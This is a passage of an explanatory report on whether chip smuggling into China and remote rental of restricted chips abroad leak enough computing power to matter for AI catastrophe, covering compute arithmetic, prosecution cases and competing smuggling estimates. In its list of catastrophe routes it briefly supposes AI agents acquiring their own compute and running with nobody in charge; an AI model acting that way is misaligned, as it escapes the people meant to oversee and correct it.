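# Whether chip smuggling and remote cloud access leak enough computing power to matter for AI catastrophe

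## Why leaked chips bear on catastrophe, and how compute is counted

AI chips are processors that do the arithmetic behind modern AI. Companies use thousands of them to train a model, which means fitting its billions of numerical parameters to data, and also use them to run the finished model. A few firms, led by the American company Nvidia, design these chips, and even fewer can manufacture them. The US government has restricted sales of the best chips to China since October 2022.

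Chinese companies still obtain some of the restricted chips. Smugglers take chips out of lawful supply chains, which officials call diversion, and move them into China. Other Chinese companies rent chips in third-country data centres over a network, which export lawyers call remote access. Compute means computing power used to train or run AI, and leakage means restricted compute that reaches, by either route, the companies Washington wants to keep it from.

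Leakage can be legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. Chips that the US government has licensed for sale to China count as a policy choice rather than a leak, however many there are.

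### The single-lever argument

Export controls, usually studied as a matter of trade and military rivalry, enter the debate on AI catastrophe through the claim that chips are the one ingredient of AI that governments can control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons. Large-scale AI work takes thousands of chips in a building that draws a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Sellers can refuse to supply a buyer with chips, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. Inspectors can measure and report computing power. A small number of firms dominate several steps of production, including design, fabrication and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. A government that controlled those steps could see who is building advanced AI and influence what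 gets built, when and by whom.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon, turn this into a draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose an international halt led by the United States and China. States would stop training more powerful models, declare their chips and let inspectors monitor them. Loss of control over AI is the main motive. But they add that a halt would also work against other large dangers, so that people who do not worry about loss of control might still support it. The routes to catastrophe on their list, with one addition at the end, are these:

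- AI systems become capable enough to disempower humanity for good, deliberately or as a side effect of other goals.
- Malicious actors use AI to develop new biological weapons or to mount cyberattacks on a wide scale.
- New capabilities undermine deterrence between states and give one of them a reason to strike first.
- A government or a small group uses AI surveillance, propaganda and policing to take extreme power.
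- Rapid automation destabilises economies.
- AI agents obtain their own computing power and keep themselves running with nobody in charge.

The last is really a variety of the first. It deserves its own line because it may take far fewer chips.

A race between developers makes most of these routes more likely, though it is not a route in itself. A company or state that would prefer to go slower (to exercise "race restraint") keeps going because a rival would otherwise overtake it. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, and they think that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

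If every route to catastrophe needs advanced chips, and a few firms supply them, then whoever controls the chips can block all the routes at once, without first settling which danger is the real one. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) relies on much the same reasoning. It proposes an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to oversee computation limits, while export controls would keep high-end hardware from states that stayed outside the agreement.

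The argument's weakest premise seems to be that every route to catastrophe needs advanced chips. Training a frontier model (one at or near the greatest scale reached at the time) takes thousands of them, but running an existing model can take very few. Besides controlling chips, the treaty would prohibit some AI research, because better algorithms can make models more capable without extra compute.

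The supply chain premise is stronger, with one large exception. Catching every smuggler would not affect the supply of chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI hardware, reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed.

Leakage matters because the argument still depends on chips staying where the people controlling them think they are. Scher and colleagues say that one purpose of chip tracking is to stop chips being smuggled out of the monitored system. A few stray chips may not matter, but enough of them would defeat the argument, and how many is enough differs a good deal from one route to the next.

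### US controls since 2022

Washington did not write its existing rules to prevent AI catastrophe. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives China's military modernisation as a reason for the first set. The latest rule comes closer to the list above, since the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the dangers. These rules slow down particular countries but do nothing to make American companies stop.

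The October 2022 rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with a slower link between chips, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its thresholds to cover those chips too, and Nvidia designed the weaker H20. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce it. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell even the H20 in China, and in August it approved such sales. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licence applications for a much stronger chip, the H200,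 case by case, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). On 19 November 2026, a rule took effect that requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies, and that formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule.

Export controls on chips have both tightened and loosened, sometimes within months. An estimate of leakage needs a date, because the same model of chip can be freely exportable, then restricted, then available under licence.

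### Units and the conversion formula

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it used. These totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, where 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew worldwide attention in early 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

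A chip's speed is the number of operations it can perform each second, and it depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. 16-bit numbers are more precise than 8-bit ones but slower to compute with. The H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations, according to Lockwood's reference notes on the chip. Specification sheets often quote speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero, which doubles the figures. For example, the University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists the 16-bit speed as 1,979 trillion, the same figure Lockwood gives for 8-bit operations, with a note that the value without sparsity is half.

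US regulators avoid the precision problem by using total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the operations. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16-bit (989 × 16) or 8-bit precision (1,979 × 8). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has put the H100 and the H200 at almost ten times the control threshold by this measure. The rule of November 2026 sets a separate threshold for data centres of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, which is close to the 750 given in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

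Researchers mostly prefer to count compute in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

To get from chips to the size of a training run, multiply four things:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

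Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It always falls short of one, since chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and some break down. Take one H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, assume 40% utilisation, and run it for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

1 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

One H100 running for 90 days therefore performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing the total FLOP of a training run by this number gives the number of H100s needed to finish it in 90 days, which is about 1,300 for DeepSeek-R1.

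The 40% utilisation is an assumption, and the result changes in proportion to it. At 30% the chip produces 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days, and at 50% it produces 3.8 × 10²¹. The choice of number format matters more. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation at 8 bits when they estimate training costs, which gives about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP for the same chip and period, two and a half times the 40% figure. Estimates that differ by a factor of about two may therefore differ only in their assumptions about utilisation and number format.

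The formula has limits that adjusting the utilisation figure cannot fix. It treats the chips as one machine, but a thousand chips spread across fifty warehouses do not form a cluster with the fast links that training needs. It also counts only a single run, while developers use more compute for experiments and failed runs.

The choice of reference chip can also mislead. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), Nvidia's newer B300 brought in most of its AI revenue by January 2026, and the H100 less than a tenth. Some published estimates of leakage therefore count in B300-equivalents. The conversion between the two units depends on the number format used. For most chips the format makes little difference, as Epoch AI notes, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. But the B300 has a fast 4-bit mode that the H100 lacks,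 so a B300 is worth more H100s in a comparison that uses this mode than in one at 8 bits. Any figure in B300-equivalents therefore needs a specified number format before it can go into the formula above.

H100e measures only arithmetic, so it is a decent guide to training but a worse one to what a stock of chips can do with a finished model. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same processor, but it also has more memory, which is a large part of what makes a chip good at running models. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

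### Three kinds of requirement

With these units it is possible to say what "enough" means, and the routes call for different answers.

Training a given model takes a certain amount of compute, measured in FLOP, regardless of how much anyone else owns. A developer with half as many chips can reach the same total by running them for twice as long, if it can wait.

Keeping up with a rival takes enough compute relative to the rival's, so a company that wants to go slower, or a government that wants to let it, will look at how much the pursuers have compared with the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute, not counting smuggled or rented chips, and that five American companies owned over 70%. It also judges that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to narrow this gap significantly. However, these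 figures combine the chips of companies that train their models separately. A government that pooled its country's chips in one project could come much closer to a leading company than the 5% suggests.

Running one copy of an existing model takes a small, fixed number of chips, determined mainly by the memory needed to hold its parameters. A model with 120 billion parameters at 8 bits each fills about 120 gigabytes, and an H100 holds 80, so two chips are enough, with some memory left for the computation. More chips would run more copies. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the parameters, nobody has to train anything.

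If 100,000 H100s leaked, to take an illustrative number, and someone managed to bring them together, they could perform 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, more than seventy times the compute of DeepSeek-R1. They would still be only about half of one per cent of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Google has about 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world total, which implies about 20 million H100e worldwide. For most of Epoch AI's estimates, the range it is 90% confident contains the true value spans a factor of about two, and an error of that size would still leave the leaked share small.

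A leak far too small to train a frontier model can still defeat an agreement to stay below the frontier. A leak of 1,000 chips would barely affect the balance between the United States and China. But the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and by the formula, 1,000 H100s pass that limit in about a month. Their draft also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

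The tests diverge further over time. The world's compute grows 2.6-fold in a year, so a leaked stock that stays the same size loses more than half of its share. Algorithms and training data also improve during that year, so the same number of FLOP trains a more capable model. Chips that have become negligible in the race are therefore more useful than before to someone who only wants to reach a fixed level of danger.

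## How restricted chips are smuggled into China, and how many

The published totals for smuggled chips in China are estimates from statistical models, since nobody has counted the chips. The models rely on criminal cases and on what Chinese dealers have told reporters. These sources also show how the chips are smuggled, and the smuggling methods explain much of the uncertainty in the totals.

### From a lawful buyer to open resale

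Chip smuggling usually starts with a sale that looks lawful, so smugglers need a buyer who is allowed to order the chips, or a company that can pass for one. Nvidia supplies server makers, which sell to cloud providers and data centres around the world. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand came under the chip licensing rules only in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, so for years buyers there could order chips that buyers in China could not.

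American prosecutors described a whole chain of this kind in March 2026, when they charged three men with diverting servers from a manufacturer widely believed to be the Californian company Supermicro. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, brokers with customers in China worked with two insiders at the manufacturer. The insiders got a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. The manufacturer often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them through its site in Taiwan to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False records showed Company-1 as the end user.

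Company-1 also had to satisfy inspectors. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set out thousands of non-working dummy servers where the real ones were supposed to be. The manufacturer's auditors saw some of them in August 2025, and the defendants later used some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspection.

Other smugglers have shipped chips out of the United States. Alan Hao Hsu's Texas company, Hao Global, had been inactive for about ten years when Hsu began buying Nvidia chips from a North Carolina supplier in October 2024. He used false shipping papers to send them abroad through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech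 smuggling network*.

The chip trade is less secretive inside China, because buying and selling the chips is legal there. Baptista, Potkin and Cherney reviewed hundreds of Chinese tender documents for the Reuters report *China acquired recently banned Nvidia chips in Super Micro, Dell servers*. They found ten institutions, including the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an earthquake agency, that had obtained servers with restricted chips in the months after Washington widened its ban in late 2023. The 11 sellers were little-known retailers. Reuters could not tell whether the retailers had smuggled the chips or stocked up before the ban, and much of the evidence from the Chinese side is uncertain in the same way.

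By the summer of 2024, American newspapers were finding many dealers in restricted chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate of smuggling so far, collects their findings. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them. The New York Times found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. One dealer said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Dealers sometimes charged one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price.

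Chips pass through so many hands between the factory and the buyer that a chipmaker can plausibly say it does not know where they end up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, took roughly this position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as placing the leak "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, a claim for investigators to test. Since Huang now accepts that the smuggling is real, the argument can move on to its size.

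### The large cases and where they stand

The Supermicro case is the largest chip-smuggling case that American prosecutors have brought. The $2.5 billion figure usually attached to it is the amount Company-1 spent on servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of servers went to China, all between late April and mid-May 2025. The true amount is probably well above that, because prosecutors also allege in the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, that most of the servers Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China. Epoch AI therefore allows for a range from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it.

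Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, and at the same average price the $510 million from those few weeks would buy about 16,000.

One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. Ruei-Tsang Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan, was still a fugitive when Sun entered his plea, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Supermicro is not a defendant and denies knowing about the scheme. Tom's Hardware also reported that the servers passed through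 a company in Thailand to the Chinese technology group Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, could be a case of similar size, but prosecutors have announced no charges against it. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip Nvidia makes). When Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs, about 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

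Missing chips may be in storage or on their way to a site still under construction rather than smuggled, and Epoch AI's model allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 having gone to China. Some later findings point towards the higher end. In early 2026, at the FBI's request, Indonesian police searched the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary and found server racks that appeared never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. A single unnamed Indonesian official told The Straits Times (*Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, 2026) that most of the hardware Megaspeed bought had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China. If Nvidia's count is right, at most 50,000 of the chips imported by November 2025 can have gone to China, although the dummy servers in the Supermicro case are a reason not to trust such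 counts completely.

Bloomberg found restricted hardware at a Shanghai data centre with ties to Megaspeed. Loan documents from November 2026 list a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra chips there, among Nvidia's most powerful products, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Alice Huang is a former Megaspeed executive). Such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said these systems were too big to smuggle. The rack's presence shows that they do get into China, but it is unclear how this one got there or whether Megaspeed sent it.

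The authorities have moved slowly against Megaspeed. The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean officers that June. Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The two departments announced no charges in a joint statement on 16 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). A week later the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send them American goods, and officials will refuse applications by default, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Singapore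 is still investigating the company and six individuals, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*.

Megaspeed says that it obeys US export controls. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed, but also that Nvidia had cut the company off after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. The blocked inspections make the lack of proof weaker evidence that Megaspeed is innocent.

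The Texas case is far smaller but much better established. Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, and prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that Hsu's sentencing was set for 18 February 2026. Epoch AI's count of 1,776 H100s, taken from the plea deal, is consistent with $50 million at about $28,000 a chip. A single buyer with all of these chips in one cluster could have finished a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's within 90 days, which would take about 1,300 chips by the formula in the previous section.

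Prosecutors in Georgia have charged three men over a separate scheme that began in 2023 and included an order worth more than $100 million, according to The Daily Signal. Tom's Hardware says that a technology company's chief executive was arrested in California over $300 million of Nvidia servers, and that Taiwan indicted nine people in 2026 for smuggling B300s. In their statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six American investigations, which together involved chips worth billions of dollars.

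Public records show very little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. The chips were part of contracts worth millions of dollars and were supplied through companies without credentials. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, C4ADS also found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in all.

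These sums are far smaller than those in the Supermicro allegations. C4ADS counted only chips that a document explicitly named, and it says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. The procurement contracts are better evidence of who buys the chips than of how many are smuggled. A university that needs a few dozen chips can get them through a public tender, but that is too few to change any estimate of the national total.

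### Epoch AI's estimate from the export side

Every smuggled chip has to leave the lawful supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimates how many chips are smuggled in two ways, from cases of diversion and from the resale market, and combines the results.

For the diversion estimate, it lists 12 cases from court papers and the press, ranging from a college student with six chips to Supermicro. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips are B200s, each worth about 2.5 H100s. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs count as 111,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumes that 80% of them are B200s. Supermicro accounts for another 141,000 H100e, so these two cases make up nearly 90% of the alleged total. Nobody has been charged in one of them, and the quantity that reached China is disputed in the other.

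The model then makes two corrections that pull in opposite directions:

smuggled total = alleged total × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that anyone has detected

The share that reached China adjusts for false reports, exaggerated reports and shipments that went elsewhere. Epoch AI sets a range for individual cases and also assumes that reporting is about 80% accurate overall. Using the middle of each range (three quarters of the Supermicro chips and half of Megaspeed's missing ones) and then cutting the total by a fifth reduces the 282,000 H100e to roughly 150,000.

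The estimate depends far more on the share of smuggling that has been detected. Epoch AI's median estimate of that share is 25%, which would mean that three chips went unnoticed for every one in the public record. The model draws each input at random from its range thousands of times. Its median result is about 530,000 H100 equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

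The table shows how the diversion total changes if the detection rate is not 25%. A quarter of 530,000 is about 132,000, which is in effect the model's figure for diversion that was both detected and real. Dividing 132,000 by other detection rates gives the other totals. The last column is the simple average of each diversion total and 700,000, the median of the resale model described next. This is rough arithmetic and does not reproduce Epoch AI's simulation.

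| Detection rate | Diversion estimate (H100e) | Averaged with the resale estimate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,300,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 25% | 530,000 | 615,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 | 460,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 | 430,000 |

The diversion estimate changes by a factor of eight between 10% and 80%, and Epoch AI says the evidence does not allow a confident choice between these extremes. It gives the upper limit of its range as 80% in the main text but 60% in a note, though in the table this difference matters much less than the choice between 10% and 25%.

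The 25% figure is based partly on detection rates for other crimes. Epoch AI cites rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, which it considers better comparisons than drug smuggling because chip smuggling involves financial fraud. It also points out that detecting a scheme is easier than intercepting a shipment. Investigators who catch a repeat offender can find years of earlier deliveries in old invoices, as they did with Company-1.

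The analogy seems reasonable for a crowd of small smugglers, but much less so for a trade in which two companies make up most of the known volume. If the median estimate of 530,000 H100e is right and a quarter of that was detected, about 400,000 H100e remain hidden, equivalent to nearly three more schemes the size of the Supermicro case or a very large number the size of Hao Global. The detection rate by volume would be higher than 25% if schemes as big as Supermicro are hard to hide for long. But Supermicro's servers were moving for well over a year before anyone outside knew, and a court case can follow the shipments by another year. A low detection rate for 2025 may therefore be partly because cases had not surfaced by April 2026, when Epoch AI published.

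### The estimate from the Chinese market

Epoch AI's resale model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year, so it does not need a detection rate of this kind. Epoch AI took this approach from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

In the model, between 38 and 150 dealers each sold between about 200 and 12,000 chips in 2024. Because these ranges are so wide, their middle is best taken as a geometric mean, which gives about 75 dealers selling about 1,600 chips each, or 118,000 chips. Some Chinese companies arrange their own smuggling without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and dividing by this share gives a total of about 144,000 chips for the year.

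The ranges for 2025 are wider because fewer reporters counted dealers that year and because one surge in smuggling was so large. After Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers turned to the grey market, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled Nvidia chips entered China in about three months. One dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million of them. Epoch AI's estimate for this period therefore allows for a dealer selling up to 40,000 chips a year.

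The median estimate is about 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper limit is so high because the model multiplies the number of dealers by the amount each sells, and both are uncertain and could be large.

This model also has a detection problem, though a milder one. Reporters can find dealers because dealers advertise, but the sales figures come from a handful of people who agreed to talk and may have had reasons to exaggerate. It can also be unclear whether a chip on sale in China was smuggled or is left over from when Nvidia could sell it there, a question Reuters could not answer about the retailers of early 2024.

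Epoch AI combines the models by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the diversion model. Its headline estimate is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI explains that the estimate is higher than a simple average of 530,000 and 700,000 because both models have a long tail of very high values, so a high draw from one raises the average even when the draw from the other is ordinary.

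Averaging also narrows the interval, perhaps by too much. The combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than the lower limit of either model. Averaging two measurements makes the result more precise if their errors are independent, but these may not be, because five of the 12 diversion cases also appear in the evidence for the resale model, and some of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale may have been Supermicro's. Someone unsure which model to believe should probably use a range closer to the full span of both, from about 200,000 to 2 million.

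Epoch AI's statement that the true total is almost certainly higher than 300,000 also depends on the Chinese market being about as large as the dealers say. The diversion model alone does not support the statement, since about 5% of its results fall below 180,000 and a larger share fall below 300,000.

### Why the other estimates are lower

In July 2025 US officials told Bloomberg they thought only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, though Bloomberg had found plans for data centres in western China with about 115,000 such chips, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025). People familiar with the investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000. The Supermicro indictment has since made the official figure hard to believe. It alleges that one scheme moved about 16,000 chips in a few weeks that spring, before the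 officials gave their estimate.

Independent researchers had already published higher estimates. Grunewald and Fist at CNAS estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a 90% interval from roughly 20,000 to 800,000. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses this figure for 2024 and adds a simulation for 2025. Its total is 452,000 H100e. The table shows the medians from Epoch AI's comparison.

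| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2025 | H100e, 2024 | H100e, 2025 | H100e, both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | – | 103,000 | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | uses CNAS | 216,000 | uses CNAS | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Most of the disagreement is about which chips the smugglers carried. Epoch AI's estimate is about 25% higher than the other two combined in number of chips, but almost 50% higher in H100e. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes that 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s. CNAS assumed about 67%, with more of the older A100s, each of which counts as only about a third of an H100. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes that about half were B200s or B300s. It has decent evidence for this, since the Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the grey market and the Supermicro indictment lists B200s among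 the restricted chips. But if the share of B200s is wrong, the total in H100e is wrong by a similar proportion, even if the number of chips is right.

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips that CNAS estimates were smuggled in 2024 as one H100e, because it assumed that smugglers carry only the best hardware. Epoch AI converted the same estimate to 103,000 H100e.

The intervals are not directly comparable either. ChinaTalk's 90% interval runs from 193,500 to 1,345,000 H100e, and these limits are exactly the sums of the lower and upper limits for 2024 and 2025. The total would reach either end only if both years were at the same extreme, so the interval is too wide unless the errors in the two years rise and fall together. Epoch AI's interval is probably too narrow, for the reasons above. Even so, the two intervals are almost equally wide, and each median lies well inside the other's interval.

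The three estimates aren't independent, because ChinaTalk's total includes CNAS's estimate and Epoch AI's resale model uses CNAS's ranges for the number of dealers and their sales. If CNAS misjudged how much the typical dealer sold in 2024, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

These estimates are also sensitive to the news. ChinaTalk's simulation gave 240,000 H100e for 2025 before the Supermicro indictment became public and 312,000 afterwards, a 30% increase, although the number of chips in China had not changed.

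The evidence seems to support a total of several hundred thousand smuggled H100e by the end of 2025, and does not rule out a million or more. Epoch AI's central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's. The total could be below 100,000 only if most of the Supermicro allegations were false and the dealers had invented much of their trade.

The estimates count chips that arrived in China, and fewer than that are now in use. Nvidia does not repair or support smuggled hardware, and ChinaTalk says its figures do not subtract chips that have burned out. ChinaTalk is also unsure how many of the smuggled chips could be used in large clusters, which engineers would have to run without Nvidia's help.

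### After 2025

All of these estimates stop at the end of 2025, so they exclude chips smuggled in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds between 2024 and 2025, and that their total computing power tripled because each chip was also much faster.

Epoch AI avoids projecting this trend forward. Part of the growth in 2025 came from the US ban on the H20, which was lifted that summer, although China then restricted H20 imports itself. Approved sales of better chips could reduce demand for smuggled ones, and investigators have broken up several of the largest smuggling operations. But each new generation of chips fits more compute into a box of the same size, so smugglers can deliver more compute with fewer boxes.

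Only scattered cases are known for 2026. NDTV's *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026) reported that trade records reviewed by Reuters show Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary importing Nvidia hardware, including H100s, between 2024 and 2026. Taiwan's indictments concern the newer B300s, and the C4ADS contracts run into January 2026. These cases show that smuggling continued, but they can't be used to estimate a yearly total.

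If smugglers moved as much compute in 2026 as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, about 480,000 H100e, the stock of smuggled compute would reach roughly 1.1 million H100e by the end of the year. If they moved half as much, it would reach about 900,000. Both figures are at least as uncertain as the 2025 estimate, and they exclude restricted chips that Chinese companies use outside China.

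## How Chinese companies rent restricted chips abroad, and how many

Chinese companies can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China. A company from another country buys the chips, installs them in a data centre outside China and sells computing time to a Chinese customer, whose engineers run programs on the chips remotely. OpenAI and Anthropic also get almost all of their computing power from cloud providers, as Epoch AI points out, but a Chinese company would need a US licence to buy the chips it rents.

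### Who buys the chips and who uses them

The best-documented arrangement is between ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and a young company named Aolani Cloud. The Wall Street Journal reported the plan in early 2026, and Tom's Hardware summarized the report in *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Under the plan, the server maker Aivres supplies about 500 racks, each with 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Aolani owns and operates in Malaysia for ByteDance's use. The hardware costs around $2.5 billion. Aolani was running only about $100 million worth of equipment at the time, and it is not clear who is paying for the expansion.

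Investors including a Singapore venture-capital firm set up Aolani in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025. It says its customers do not own the chips or have any claim over them, and the arrangement's legality depended on that.

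Often another company in the chain provides the building and the electricity. *美, 중국의 해외 AI 반도체 사용 막는다…동남아 AIDC '대출 리스크' 부상* (황, 2026) reports that DayOne, a Singapore data-centre firm, earned 69% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from a single customer, which Reuters presumes to be ByteDance. It also explains that such firms pay for construction by signing long leases with a few large customers and borrowing against the expected rent. In October 2026 DayOne raised about $3.7 billion in this way to expand in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore.

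Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). A contract that long can be economically close to a purchase, even though the customer does not own the chips. In December 2025 the Chinese technology group Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or $80,000 a chip. Aolani's racks cost about $70,000 a chip. If the Japanese provider paid a similar price, Tencent's contract would cover the whole cost of the hardware, though perhaps not the electricity and the building as well.

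### Why renting was lawful when buying was not

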